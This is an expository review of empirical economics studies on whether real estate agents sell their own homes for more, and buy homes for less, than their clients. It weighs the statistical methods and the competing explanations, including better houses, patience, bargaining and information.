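When the houses on a block are nearly identical, an owner can learn a good deal from the neighbors' sale prices. Those prices are less informative on a mixed block, so the owner depends more on the agent. To measure how varied each block was, Levitt and Syverson sorted houses into 21 styles, such as ranch, colonial and prairie, then squared each style's share of the block's sales and added up the squares. A block where every house is a ranch scores 1, and a block with equal numbers of four styles scores 0.25.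 They then divided the blocks into three groups of equal size.

The premium was 2 percentage points higher on the most varied blocks than on the most uniform ones. This difference is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A second measure of variety, based on price differences between houses on the same block, gave similar results. The extra days on the market fit the prediction less well. They were highest in the middle group, and the differences among the three groups are small enough to be due to chance.

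This price pattern could also arise because agents own better houses. Near-identical ranch houses in a row can't differ much in quality, and the MLS entry probably captures most of what matters. Houses on a mixed block can differ more in ways that nobody recorded. The test result is therefore consistent with biased advice, but it doesn't rule out that agents own better houses.

The internet gave sellers another way to learn about prices. During the study period, the *Chicago Tribune* began posting sale prices on its website, the public gained access to a limited version of the MLS, and online services began estimating home values. As Levitt and Syverson expected, the price premium on agents' own homes fell from 4.9 percent in 1992–1995 to 2.9 percent in 2000–2002, and the extra time those homes spent on the market fell from about two weeks to less than three days.

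Most of the fall in the premium had happened by 1996–1999, when the internet was only beginning to spread widely. After subtracting the cost of waiting, the premium was 2.8 percent in both of the later periods. Houses in the Chicago market also began to sell faster, and one listed in 1999 took about 42 days less to sell than a similar one listed in 1993. When every house sells quickly, the gap in time on market between agents' and clients' homes can't be as large. A stronger test would compare towns that gained online price information at different times, because other changes in the regional market would affect both the towns that got it early and the towns that got it late.

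#### Sales with no separate buyer's agent

Some buyers had no agent or shared the seller's agent. When the seller was an agent, these buyers paid 1.9 percent more than buyers with their own agent. The working paper's introduction gives 1.7 percent, but 1.9 matches the detailed discussion and the results table, where the premium is 5.2 percent without a separate buyer's agent and 3.3 percent with one. When the seller was a client, not having a separate buyer's agent changed the price by only 0.05 percent, well within the margin of error.

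Levitt and Syverson's explanation is that buyers without an agent know less and are easier to overcharge, but agents take advantage of this only when selling their own houses. The commission gives agents a reason to treat clients' sales differently. With no buyer's agent to pay, the listing side keeps the whole 6 percent, so the listing agent's earnings on a $300,000 house double from about $4,500 to $9,000.

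Suppose the listing agent could press such a buyer to pay another $5,000. On a client's house, the agent would earn $150 more if the buyer agreed, but would lose $4,500 if the buyer walked away and the next one had an agent. Pressing is worthwhile for the agent only if the chance of losing the buyer is below about 3 percent. On the agent's own house, the agent would keep nearly all of the $5,000, so pressing would be worthwhile up to about a 50 percent chance of losing the buyer, leaving aside the cost of finding another.

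Of the three comparisons, this one is the hardest to explain by the quality of agents' houses, since a better kitchen should appeal to buyers whether or not they have an agent. But buyers choose whether to hire an agent, and those without one may want different houses. The comparison also shows a problem slightly different from biased advice. Here the agent knows more than the buyer, and the client may lose money because the agent does not use that knowledge to press the buyer, even if none of the agent's advice is misleading.

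### Houses and condominiums in Texas

*Conflicts between principals and agents* (Rutherford, Springer and Yavas, 2005) made the same comparison for houses in Texas, using MLS data from 1998 to 2002. Agents owned about 3.2 percent of the listed homes. Their own houses sold for about 4.5 percent more than comparable client-owned houses, and the estimated premium was as high as 7 percent in some versions of the model. Unlike in Chicago, agents' houses took about as long to sell as clients'.

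The difference in method probably does not explain the different results for time on the market. Rutherford and colleagues used a duration model, which can include listings that ended without a sale, while Levitt and Syverson's 9.5-day delay comes from completed sales. But Levitt and Syverson also found a delay when they accounted for withdrawn listings.

If the Texas result is right, patience cannot explain the premium there, because agents got more money without a longer wait. The result is less helpful for telling whether the premium comes from agents' advice or their effort. In Chicago, the longer wait was the main evidence against the idea that agents simply work harder on their own homes. But in the model that Rutherford and colleagues use, agents both work harder on their own homes and ask more for them. The extra work brings more buyers and the higher price turns more of them away,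 so time on the market can rise, fall or stay the same.

In *Evidence of Information Asymmetries in the Market for Residential Condominiums* (2007), Rutherford, Springer and Yavas then studied condominiums in the same area. Condominiums resemble one another more than houses do, so it is easier to compare similar properties. The data covered 21,051 listings, of which about 9,500 did not sell. Because the unsold units had no sale prices, the researchers estimated how likely each unit was to sell and adjusted the price model accordingly.

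Agents' own condominiums sold for roughly 3 to 7 percent more than their clients', a premium similar to the one for houses, but this time agents had to wait longer to get the higher price. The length of the wait is uncertain because the MLS did not show when a unit had been withdrawn and relisted. Relisting restarted the count of days on the market, so the recorded time could be shorter than the actual time.

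The information explanation doesn't easily account for the size of the condominium premium. Owners of similar units should be able to judge their value from recent sales nearby, as owners on Chicago's uniform blocks could, so the premium should be smaller than for houses. It was not, possibly because units differ in ways that matter to buyers, such as the view or the floor. Another possible reason is that many of the agents may have been investors who bought cheaply and improved the units before selling. Rutherford and colleagues could not tell from the data why the agents had bought the units.

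### Estimating price and time together

Price and time on market affect each other. A seller who asks for more usually waits longer, and a seller who can wait may get more. In *Examining Both Sides of the Transaction* (2017), a draft of an article published in 2021, Hayunga and Munneke accounted for this when they analyzed more than 200,000 sales in the Dallas–Fort Worth area from 2002 to 2013.

They first ran separate regressions for price and time on the market, much like those in the Chicago study, and got similar results. Agents' own homes sold for 5.0 percent more and took about 4 days longer. They then estimated the two equations together, using the number of competing homes to separate the effect of price on time from the effect of time on price. Competing homes were those within a mile, of similar price, size and age, that were for sale on the same days. The time equation includes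 total competition, and the price equation includes competition per day on the market. With the joint estimate, the premium fell to 2.1 percent, and the difference in time was no longer significant.

Hayunga and Munneke conclude that agents do not uniformly advise clients to sell too quickly. Their results weaken the case for a large, general bias, but the fall from 5.0 to 2.1 percent has more than one cause. The simpler regressions compared agents with all other sellers, including companies and government agencies, whereas the joint model compared agents with individual sellers and also controlled for foreclosures, the buyer's financing and the listing agent's experience.

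The joint model also holds time on market constant when it estimates the price premium, so the 2.1 percent is the premium agents get over individual sellers whose homes spent equally long on the market. If agents get more for their own homes partly by waiting longer, this estimate leaves out that part of the client's loss. It is evidence that agents have some advantage apart from waiting, but it is not a corrected version of the Chicago estimate.

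| Study | Homes | Agent-owned premium | Time on market of agents' own homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt and Syverson | Chicago suburbs, houses | 3.7% | 9.5 days longer |
| Rutherford and colleagues (2005) | Texas, houses | About 4.5% | No significant difference |
| Rutherford and colleagues (2007) | Texas, condominiums | About 3–7% | Longer |
| Hayunga and Munneke, separate equations | Dallas–Fort Worth, houses | 5.0% | About 4 days longer |
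| Hayunga and Munneke, joint equations | Dallas–Fort Worth, houses | 2.1% | No significant difference |

Every row shows a price premium for agents' own homes, but how much longer those homes take to sell depends on the market, the kind of home and the statistical model. All of these sales took place in the United States. The closest evidence from abroad, Agarwal, He and Sing (2019), covers homes that agents in Singapore bought for themselves.

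### Agents with their own homes on the market

An agent's own listing may also harm clients by taking up the agent's time. Bian, Turnbull and Waller (2017), in *Client Externality Effects Of Agents Selling Their Own Properties*, model an agent who divides effort among listings so that another hour would bring the same reward on any of them. The agent's own home is like a listing with a very large commission, so in the model, adding it leads the agent to work more in total but less on each client's home.

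The researchers tested this with 10,818 listings from central Virginia between 1999 and 2009. They included only homes priced between $75,000 and $265,000, where agents' and clients' homes were most comparable. Of these listings, 1,215 (about 11 percent) were clients' homes on the market at the same time as a home owned by the client's agent. The agent's home was similar to the client's in size and asking price, so both could attract the same buyers.

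According to the published summary, these clients' homes took 30 to 46 percent longer to sell and sold for 1.8 percent less. Bian and colleagues prefer a model that estimates price and time together. In that model, over the full period, clients' homes took about 55 percent longer to sell, or 64 extra days, and sold for 1.3 percent less, or about $1,800. In the rising market before 2007, the loss was 1.9 percent, or about $2,800. From 2007 to 2009, neither effect was statistically significant in the same model.

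The evidence for a lower price is fragile. The effect disappears in a simple price regression over the full period, and it loses statistical significance when the researchers pair each affected home with a similar home whose agent had no property of their own for sale. The delay still appears in the paired comparison.

Part of the delay may come from how the study defines the affected homes. A client's home that stays on the market for a year is much more likely to overlap with one of the agent's own listings than a home that sells in a week. Slow-selling homes would therefore be more common in the affected group even if agents gave every listing equal attention. Counting only overlaps with homes that the agent already had on the market when the client signed up would reduce this problem.

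The pairing also matches the houses but not the agents. Agents who buy and sell for themselves may serve their clients differently even when they have no home of their own for sale. Comparing the same agent's clients at different times would remove these lasting differences. Two or more agent-owned listings should also distract an agent more than one does, but in the preferred model they caused no significant further delay.

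Divided attention would help explain why time on market varies so much between studies. In Virginia, agents' own homes sold for more than clients' homes and sold faster, while in Chicago agents' own homes took longer to sell. The balance between extra work and holding out for a higher price could easily differ between markets.

In Virginia, about 42 percent of agents' own listings expired or left the market unsold, compared with 31 percent of client-owned listings. These shares do not account for differences between the homes, but they are consistent with the Chicago finding that agents' own listings were slightly less likely to sell.

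### Relatives and experienced clients

If the commission leads agents to give clients worse service or advice, people whom agents care about should do better than other clients. Lopez (2021), in *Asymmetric information and personal affiliations in brokered housing transactions*, tested this using data on Las Vegas-area sales that identify sellers who hold a real estate license and those personally connected to a license holder. Licensed sellers got about 1.6 percent, or $3,200, more for their homes than unlicensed ones. Spouses, siblings, parents and others close to a license holder got about the same premium.

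Results for spouses are not very informative, because a married agent's home may be in the other partner's name. Siblings and parents usually have their own homes, so if they get the same premium, either agents serve their relatives better than other clients, or relatives also benefit from an agent's advice on what to buy and how to improve it. Lopez also found that agents and their relatives withdrew homes unsold more often than other sellers, which suggests that both groups were more willing to refuse a disappointing offer.

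The 1.6 percent premium is well below the estimates from Chicago and the simpler Texas models. It is close to Hayunga and Munneke's 2.1 percent, though the two studies use different markets and methods. Even 1.6 percent is more than many sellers could save by bargaining over the commission. On a $200,000 house, the premium is $3,200, while lowering the commission rate by one percentage point saves $2,000.

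Bono, Benefield and Allen (2021), in *Do As I Say and As I Do*, looked instead at income-producing residential properties, whose owners tend to have more experience of the market than ordinary homeowners. They found no difference between agent-owned and client-owned properties in price or time on market.

Bono and colleagues conclude that the premium in earlier studies comes from clients' lack of information rather than from lazy agents. A lazy agent would presumably neglect investors too, but an experienced investor can recognize good advice and act on it. This explanation can hold even if agents give all their clients honest advice, because inexperienced homeowners might ignore advice that agents follow themselves. Those homeowners would then get less for their homes, but the percentage commission would not be the cause.

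Neglect could still play a part, since experienced owners may also notice sooner when an agent is doing too little. The result is also consistent with agents simply owning better houses. Buyers of rental property care mainly about income, so tasteful decoration or a well-kept garden, which an MLS entry can easily miss, should add less to the price than it would for a family home.

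## Whether agents simply own better houses

If agents tend to own houses with better kitchens or fresher paint than the data show, their homes would sell for more even if every client received perfect advice. The resulting error in the agent-owned premium is called omitted variable bias, which occurs when a regression leaves out a factor related to both the outcome (here, price) and the factor under study (here, agent ownership).

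Leaving one feature out of the regression changes the estimated premium by roughly the feature's value multiplied by the difference in how common it is in agents' and clients' homes. Suppose a remodeled kitchen adds 10 percent to the price, and 30 percent of agents' homes have one but 10 percent of clients' homes do. Leaving out kitchens would add 2 percentage points to the premium.

The Chicago listings are some evidence that agents own better houses. Listings for agents' own homes were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others on the same block to use the word "new", 3.4 points more likely to use "renovated" or "remodeled", and 3.3 points more likely to mention granite, which appeared in only 2 percent of all listings. Levitt and Syverson controlled for all of these words, but it is still unclear how much the houses differed in other ways.

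### Checks on the Chicago estimate

When Levitt and Syverson controlled for their list of 61 words and phrases, and then added a fixed effect for each block, the premium fell only from 4.2 to 3.7 percent. They also dropped the 15,232 homes whose descriptions suggested unusual disrepair, such as those sold "as-is". The premium was still 3.6 percent and the delay 9.2 days, so run-down client homes do not explain the result.

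Adding the words and block effects had raised the share of price variation that the model explained from 88.6 to 95.8 percent. The researchers then estimated that if the premium kept falling at the same rate until the model explained all the variation, it would end at 3.4 percent. The same calculation cuts the delay from 9.5 to 5.7 days.

This extrapolation assumes that unrecorded features are related to agent ownership in the same way as recorded ones. Most of the gain in explained variation came from the block effects, which describe locations, while the missing features are mostly inside the house. The descriptive words may be a better guide to those features. Adding the words alone lowered the premium by 0.4 points while raising the share of variation explained by only one point. At that rate, accounting for the remaining variation would lower the premium to about 2 percent.

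The extrapolated delay is even less reliable, because the full model explains only 38 percent of the variation in time on market. If the calculation starts from the regression that controls only for size, the estimate is that agents' homes sell about 8 days sooner than clients' homes.

With a fixed effect for each agent, Levitt and Syverson found that agents' own homes sold for 2.9 percent more than their clients' homes and took 6.5 days longer to sell. The fixed effect controls for any lasting difference in skill between agents who sell their own homes and agents who do not, but it does not control for any tendency for agents to own better houses than their clients.

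### Turning descriptions into data

Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020) argue in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* that earlier researchers had much of the missing information but did not use it. The listing agent, who has usually been inside the house, writes the description in the MLS entry. That description can mention the house's quality (lasting workmanship and materials) and condition (current upkeep).

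One pair of Phoenix houses shows how much of a price difference the listing text can explain. Both had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and about 1,480 square feet. They sold in the same census tract within two weeks of each other in October 2002, one for $124,000 and the other for $88,000. The listing for the first praised a custom kitchen, a pool and a spa, while the second house needed cosmetic repairs and its pool needed replastering. A model without the listing text left a price gap of about 37 percent unexplained. Adding the text reduced that gap to about 5 percent.

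The study's April 2018 draft, *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018), added more than 1,000 words to each city's regression. The September draft, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018), added about 600, with almost the same results. The data cover about 105,000 sales in the Atlanta area from 2007 to 2016 and 275,000 in the Phoenix area from 2000 to 2013, excluding foreclosures and other distressed sales.

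The researchers corrected spelling, changed plurals to singulars and removed common words such as "the". They kept the 2,000 most frequent words in each city, out of more than 50,000 different words. Each word became a variable equal to 1 if it appeared in a description and 0 otherwise. They also removed phrases such as "owner agent", which only repeat that an agent owns the house.

To choose among the 2,000 words they used LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients. It picks the coefficients that minimize

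sum of squared prediction errors + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the word coefficients)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a word improves the predictions too little to offset its penalty, its coefficient is exactly zero, which removes the word from the model.

Using LASSO to choose only the words that predict price could leave much of the bias in place. Suppose that homes advertised with "new paint" sell for 1 percent more, and that the phrase appears in 30 percent of agents' own listings but 10 percent of their clients'. Leaving it out adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimated premium, and leaving out ten such phrases could add 2 points. LASSO might discard all ten because each predicts price only weakly.

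Liu and colleagues therefore used double selection, a method developed by the econometrician Alexandre Belloni and others. They ran LASSO once to find words that predict price, and again to find words that predict whether an agent owns the house. They then added every word selected in either step to the standard controls in an ordinary hedonic regression, without LASSO's penalty.

In Phoenix, 543 words predicted price and 130 predicted ownership. Since 60 were on both lists, the final regression included 613.

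Phrases such as "lake view" and "city light" predicted a higher price but not agent ownership. Phrases such as "new carpet", "new paint" and "new kitchen" distinguished agents' own listings. "Granite slab" predicted both a higher price and agent ownership, while "estate sale" predicted a lower price and client ownership.

### The premium after adding the words

The table gives the results from the September draft for houses that were neither vacant nor rented out, with standard errors in parentheses. The last three rows add a fixed effect for each house, which limits the sample to houses that sold more than once.

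| Controls in the regression | Atlanta premium | Phoenix premium |
|---|---|---|
| Standard characteristics, no words | 3.3% (1.3) | 4.1% (0.4) |
| Levitt and Syverson's word list | 2.0% (1.1) | 3.2% (0.3) |
| Words chosen by double selection | 1.5% (1.0) | 1.7% (0.3) |
| House fixed effect, no words | 6.2% (2.3) | 2.9% (0.5) |
| House fixed effect, Levitt and Syverson's list | 3.3% (2.1) | 1.8% (0.4) |
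| House fixed effect, double selection | 2.0% (2.4) | 1.3% (0.4) |

With the selected words included, the premium falls by more than half in both cities and is no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents do not use their informational advantage against their clients.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The estimates for the two cities are nearly the same and differ mainly in precision, since Phoenix had about 16,700 agent-owned sales and Atlanta only about 2,000. The 95 percent confidence interval for Atlanta runs from about −0.5 to 3.5 percent, which includes both zero and the original 3.3 percent. In Phoenix the remaining 1.7 percent is clearly above zero, comes to about $3,500 on the median house, and is close to the 1.6 percent that Lopez found in Las Vegas.

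To show that their method would have detected a real premium, the researchers simulated sales with known premiums, 500 times for each size of premium. They report that the method reliably detects a premium as small as 1.5 percent in Atlanta. But with a standard error of 1.0, a true premium of 1.5 percent would be significant at the 5 percent level only about a third of the time. The simulation may be too optimistic because it draws each house's error separately, whereas the standard errors in the table allow for errors shared by houses sold in the same place, in the same period or by the same agent.

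### Is the fall a statistical artifact?

A regression with hundreds of extra variables can fit chance patterns in the data. To test for this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions randomly among the houses and reran the regression with the same list of words. If the number of variables alone had caused the fall in the premium, the shuffled text should have lowered it too. In Phoenix, the premium stayed at 3.6 percent with shuffled text, while the real text had lowered it to 1.5 percent in the same sample. In Atlanta, it was 3.0 percent with shuffled text, 2.9 percent with no text and 1.7 percent with the real text.

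They also chose the words using a random half of the sales and estimated the premium on the other half, and the results were nearly identical. The fall in the premium therefore reflects real differences between the descriptions of agents' and clients' homes.

The words that double selection rejected still carried some information. When the researchers controlled for only those words, about 1,400 in each city, the premium fell from 3.6 to 2.8 percent in Phoenix and from 2.9 to 2.2 percent in Atlanta. Many weak clues about a house can add up, so the chosen words may still miss some differences in quality.

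In the April draft, accounting only for words associated with higher prices lowered the Phoenix premium from 3.5 to 2.2 percent, while accounting only for words associated with lower prices lowered it to 3.2 percent. Most of the fall therefore comes from good things agents wrote about their own homes, rather than from faults in their clients' homes.

### Periods, neighborhoods and narrower comparisons

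Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis for different stages of the housing market. They also used a method from Rutherford and colleagues' study of Texas houses to narrow the sample to neighborhoods where an agent's own home had sold, and to listing agents who had sold at least one home of their own.

| City and period | No words | Selected words | Selected words, narrower sample |
|---|---|---|---|
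| Phoenix, 2000–2003 | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Phoenix, 2004–2006 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Phoenix, 2007–2009 | 4.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% (not significant) |
| Phoenix, 2010–2013 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Atlanta, 2007–2011 | 2.1% | 0.9% (not significant) | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Atlanta, 2012–2016 | 3.3% | 2.0% (not significant) | 2.0% (not significant) |

In the narrower sample, the estimated premium for Phoenix in 2007–2009 is twice as large as the one for 2004–2006, but it is less precise and so, unlike the earlier estimate, is not statistically significant. The later result is therefore weak evidence that the premium had disappeared.

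The trend in Phoenix is a problem for the information explanation. The premium fell in Chicago as the internet spread, but in Phoenix it rose from 2000 to 2013, while websites such as Zillow were making prices much easier to look up. The rise remains after controlling for the words in listing descriptions, so a growing difference in the features they mention does not explain it.

The April draft also re-examined the Chicago finding that the premium is larger where houses are more varied. Liu and colleagues measured variety by how much houses in a neighborhood differed in floor area. Without controlling for the words, the Phoenix premium was 3.9 percent in the most varied neighborhoods and 2.9 percent in the most uniform. Controlling for them reduced those premiums to 1.7 and 1.4 percent. In Atlanta, the gap between the most varied and most uniform neighborhoods was 1.6 points without the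 control and disappeared with it. In these two cities, most of the pattern seems to come from differences between the houses.

A comparison by neighborhood income gives the information explanation more support. The researchers expected that owners in lower-income neighborhoods might know less about the market. In Phoenix, the premium with the words included was 3.1 percent in lower-income neighborhoods and 1.2 percent in higher-income ones. The Atlanta estimates do not follow this pattern, but they are too imprecise to be strong evidence against it.

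### Whether better houses sell faster

Levitt and Syverson's main argument against the better-house explanation was that better houses should sell faster, but larger houses in their data did not. The evidence from descriptive words is mixed. Homes described as "immaculate" or "mint" sold 11 to 13 days sooner than otherwise similar homes, but homes with granite took 12 days longer and those described as "gourmet" 9 days longer. Compared with other sellers on the block, agents used "granite" and "gourmet" more often for their own homes, and "immaculate" and "mint" less often.

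The estimated extra time that agents' homes took to sell fell from 16.9 to 11.0 days when Levitt and Syverson added controls for age, style, fittings and the listing agent's number of sales. The recorded features of agents' homes therefore seem, on balance, to go with slower sales, because controlling for features that sped up sales would have increased the estimate. This makes the delay weaker evidence against the explanation that agents simply own better houses.

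In Atlanta and Phoenix, agents' homes took only slightly longer to sell than clients' homes. Before controlling for the words in the listings, Liu and colleagues estimated a difference of about two days in each city, which could easily be due to chance. With that control, the estimates were 0.7 days in Atlanta and 1.7 in Phoenix. During the housing bust, however, agents' homes in Phoenix took 9.8 days longer. Holding out for a better offer may explain part of the premium in that period, but there is little sign of it in the other periods.

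### Whether listing text is a proper control

It is right to control for a feature, such as a lake view, that the house would have had whoever was selling. Paint and carpet are harder cases, because an agent who owns the house may have replaced them in order to keep the higher price. If so, the new paint is part of how ownership changes the way the agent sells the house, and controlling for the word that describes it removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure.

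Suppose that $3,000 of paint and carpet would raise the price of a $300,000 house by $6,000. An agent who owns the house gains about $3,000 by doing the work. If a client owns it, the client gains $2,640 after paying for the work and the added commission, while the listing agent gains $90 and may have to find and supervise the painters. The agent could easily decide not to suggest the work.

If agents do this work on their own homes but never suggest it to clients, a regression that doesn't control for the words "new paint" and "new carpet" gives a premium of 2 percent. That overstates the client's loss, which is $2,640, or 0.9 percent of the price, because it ignores the $3,000 cost of the work. Controlling for those words reduces the premium to zero, although the client's loss is the same. Levitt and Syverson acknowledge the first error, noting that their estimate of the agent's advantage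 is too high if agents spend more on their own homes.

Double selection makes this problem harder to avoid because it selects words that predict agent ownership, whether they describe the kind of house agents buy or what agents do to a house before selling it. However, Liu and colleagues found similar results when they used only the words that predicted price, so words chosen only because they predicted ownership cannot account for most of the fall. The price words can still raise the same problem, because a granite counter can also be an improvement made for the sale.

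When sales of the same house in Phoenix are compared, agents still earn a 2.9 percent premium on their own homes. A house's location and original construction are the same at both sales, so they cannot explain this premium. Controlling for the words in the listing lowers it by 1.6 points, to 1.3 percent. In the broader sample of occupied houses, which includes those that sold only once, the same control lowers the premium by 2.1 points. Much of what the words capture therefore seems to be something that changed between sales, such as a renovation, better upkeep or a different style of description.

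Some of these changes would have happened without any conflict of interest. Agents may keep their homes in better repair because they like nice houses or know reliable contractors. Clients may also turn down an agent's advice to repaint. The data do not record what agents advised, so they cannot be used to tell how much of the 1.6 points comes from neglect of clients.

A few of the words don't describe the house. In the April draft, the single words that most strongly predicted agent ownership in Atlanta included "realize", "highlight", "friend" and "gathering". These may come from stock phrases that a few agents reused in their own listings. Controlling for them mainly removes differences in how agents write, which may reflect how hard they are trying to sell.

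Agents also choose what to leave out of a listing. Bian, Waller and colleagues (2017), in *Why Disclose Less Information?*, studied more than 300,000 listings in central Virginia from 2001 to 2013. Agents used significantly fewer photographs and words to list homes they owned, especially expensive or unusual ones. For most homes, more information went with a higher price and a quicker sale, but for expensive and unusual homes it went with a lower price and a slower sale.

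Bian and colleagues suggest that buyers of such homes differ more in taste. A buyer who wants a French country kitchen may skip a house advertised with a Tuscan one, but might like the house after a visit. Agents may leave out such details more often for their own homes than for clients' homes, because a client can easily check the listing and might take a short description as a sign of laziness.

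If agents leave good features out of their own listings, the text makes their homes look worse than they are, and some of the value of those features stays in the estimated premium. This error is in the opposite direction from the one caused by controlling for new paint. It may be small in Phoenix, where descriptions averaged 437 characters for agents' own homes and 426 for clients' homes.

Listing photographs could reveal features that the text omits, but they usually show a house after the seller has prepared it for sale. To separate the original quality of an agent's house from the work the agent did to sell it, researchers would need a record of the house's condition before that work began, such as an inspection report or photographs from the day the owner decided to sell.

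## What agents pay when they buy homes for themselves

When an agent buys a house, the price reflects its condition under the previous owner, so the agent's own improvements, such as repainting, cannot distort the comparison. The agent also has no client to advise and keeps every dollar saved. Purchases therefore give a second measure of what an agent's knowledge and bargaining skill are worth.

If agents have a taste for good houses, unrecorded quality inflates their premium when they sell. When they buy, it makes them pay more than the model predicts, which would hide any bargaining skill. But some agents may look for shabby houses to fix up, and unrecorded faults would then lower the price they pay. An agent who bought run-down houses and sold renovated ones would show both a discount and a premium without being any better at bargaining.

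### Apartments in Singapore

Agarwal, He and colleagues (2019), in *Do real estate agents have information advantages in housing markets?*, studied 108,534 purchases of private apartments and condominiums in Singapore from 1995 to 2012. They left out public housing, about four-fifths of the country's homes, because the government regulates that market heavily. They matched buyers' names to the public register of licensed agents as of May 2014 and identified 5,775 purchases by agents. Some of those buyers may have become agents only after they bought, and some who were agents when they bought had probably left the business by 2014. Both errors mix agents with other buyers, so agents' true discount may be larger than the estimate.

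Agents paid 2.54 percent less than other buyers for comparable homes, or about S$25,000 on the average price of S$970,000. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.9 to 3.2 percent. The regression controls for location only by which of 28 districts the home is in, and for height only by whether it is on the ninth floor or above, so two apartments that look alike in the data can still differ a good deal.

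A fixed effect for each home allows a stricter comparison. Among 2,874 sales of homes that sold more than once, agents paid 1.5 percent less than other buyers for the same home. The discount shrank with this control, although it should have grown if agents preferred better homes. This suggests that agents tend to buy homes slightly worse than their recorded features imply, but the change could also come from the much smaller sample.

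| Purchases compared | Agents' discount |
|---|---|
| All purchases | 2.5% |
| Repeat sales of the same home | 1.5% |
| Buildings with the least varied prices | 1.3% |
| Buildings with moderately varied prices | 1.6% |
| Buildings with the most varied prices | 4.1% |
| Agents with more listings than the median | 3.0% |
| Agents with fewer listings than the median | 2.0% |
| Before October 2010 | 2.7% |
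| After October 2010 | 0.9% (not significant) |

Agents' discount was larger in buildings with widely varying prices, just as their premium was larger on Chicago's most varied blocks, and the same objection applies. Apartments in those buildings may differ more in view or condition, so agents who picked the worse ones would seem to get a larger discount. In Las Vegas, Lopez measured more directly what the public can find out. The premium on agents' sales was smaller where public property records were more informative, and appraisal training increased it.

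Agents also got a discount of about 2.5 percent on new apartments bought from developers. Superior information is a harder explanation to support here, because a developer who has priced a whole building presumably knows what each unit is worth. The discount may instead reflect agents choosing the cheaper units in each building, since the regression records too little about the units to adjust for such differences.

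In October 2010 Singapore set up a regulator, the Council for Estate Agencies, which barred agents from representing the buyer and the seller in the same deal. The estimated discount then fell by about two-thirds. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the fall to the regulator, but they had only two years of data after the change, and the fall is not statistically significant. Property websites were also spreading at the time. If the new rules did cause the fall, part of the earlier discount came from practices that the regulator ended, and some of it may have come at clients' expense. An agent who buys a home they were hired to sell gains if the client underprices it.

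### Finding cheap homes and bargaining harder

Singapore has no widely used multiple listing service, and agents mostly get their listings directly from sellers, so an agent may know about homes that other buyers have not seen. Agarwal and colleagues used asking prices from property websites to estimate how much of agents' discount came from finding cheap homes and how much from bargaining. In about 2,100 resales from 2010 to 2012, agents got 1.8 percent more off the asking price than other buyers did, so bargaining accounted for about 70 percent of the overall discount.

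They attribute another 20 percent to agents choosing homes with asking prices 0.5 percent lower, but the regression behind that figure predicts which of the available homes an agent will buy, not how much lower the asking price will be. It found that a 10 percent higher asking price lowers the chance of purchase by about 0.05 percentage points. In a direct comparison, the asking prices of the homes that agents bought were 1.3 percent lower, give or take about 4 points. The evidence for harder bargaining is better, though most of it comes from after October 2010, when the overall discount was no longer distinguishable from zero.

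Buyers can bargain harder if they know what the seller paid, since sellers tend to judge offers against their own purchase price, according to earlier research. Agents in Singapore can look up past prices on a government website or in their firm's database. When the asking price was far above the previous sale price, agents got discounts about 3 percentage points larger than other buyers did, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. The government website is open to everyone, so any advantage may come from knowing to check it.

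Agents did not appear to seek out desperate sellers. Owners involved in lawsuits sold for 3.5 percent less than others, but agents were no more likely than other buyers to buy from them.

However, agents were more likely to buy from other agents. If the seller was an agent, the chance that the buyer was one too rose by about 3 percentage points, a large increase when agents make only about 5 percent of all purchases. In *Information Frictions in Real Estate Markets*, a review of this research, Broxterman and Zhou (2022) describe a theory that predicts this pattern, in which people who know less are reluctant to trade with people who know more, so the well informed end up trading with one another. Agents also hear about homes from colleagues, which would produce the same pattern even if no one were reluctant to trade with agents.

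### Agents, companies and individuals in Dallas

Hayunga and Munneke studied both purchases and sales in the Dallas–Fort Worth area. Agents bought for 1.2 percent less than individuals did, or about $2,100 on the average home. In Singapore, agents bought homes that had been listed for over a third less time, but the homes they bought in Dallas had been on the market about four days longer than expected. The Dallas agents were evidently not getting their discount by reaching new listings first.

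Some of the 1.2 percent could come from the commission. An agent who needs no buyer's agent can offer to give up the buyer's side of the commission, typically 3 percent at the time, in return for a lower price. Sellers do not seem to pass on this saving routinely. HousingWire reports that a study of 2.3 million sales in three other cities found no discount for buyers without an agent. But an agent is better placed than most buyers to ask for one.

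Companies appeared to do far better than agents as buyers and worse than individuals as sellers. They bought for about 11 percent less than individuals, but also sold for about 3 percent less. This makes little sense as bargaining, but it would be natural if companies traded in houses with unrecorded faults. To separate the two, Hayunga and Munneke used a model in which each type of trader has a bargaining edge b and trades in homes whose unrecorded quality adds q to the price:

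effect on price when selling = q + b

effect on price when buying = q − b

Here, b is half the difference between the two effects, and q is half their sum. For companies, b is (−3.3 + 11.3)/2, or 4.0, and q is (−3.3 − 11.3)/2, or −7.3. The table gives approximate percentages, all relative to individuals.

| Type of trader | Effect when selling | Effect when buying | Bargaining edge (b) | Unrecorded quality (q) |
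|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | +2.1 | −1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 (not significant) |
| Companies | −3.3 | −11.3 | 4.0 | −7.3 |
| Government agencies | −6.2 | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.4 |
| Estates and trusts | −4.7 | +5.2 | −5.0 | 0.2 (not significant) |

By this measure, companies, which the study takes to be mostly investors, bargain better than agents, and agents bargain better than individuals. The government's disadvantage comes from foreclosed homes and is no longer significant when they are excluded. The University of Georgia's own summary, *Who you bargain against can impact your home price*, describes 3.4 percent as the extra profit agents make when they sell, but that figure is the sum of 1.7 percent on the purchase and 1.7 percent on the sale.

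The model assumes that the homes each type of trader buys have the same unrecorded quality as the homes it sells, which is not true of anyone who renovates. Suppose an agent with no bargaining skill buys houses whose worn condition lowers the price by 1.7 percent and sells houses whose new paint and carpet raise it by 1.7 percent. The model's estimates would show a bargaining edge of 1.7 percent and no difference in quality. This objection is stronger for companies, since investors commonly make money by renovating.

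Agents' estimated discount was 1.6 percent during both the housing boom and the bust, and 2.7 percent from 2010 to 2013. Like the premium in Phoenix, it did not visibly shrink as online price information spread.

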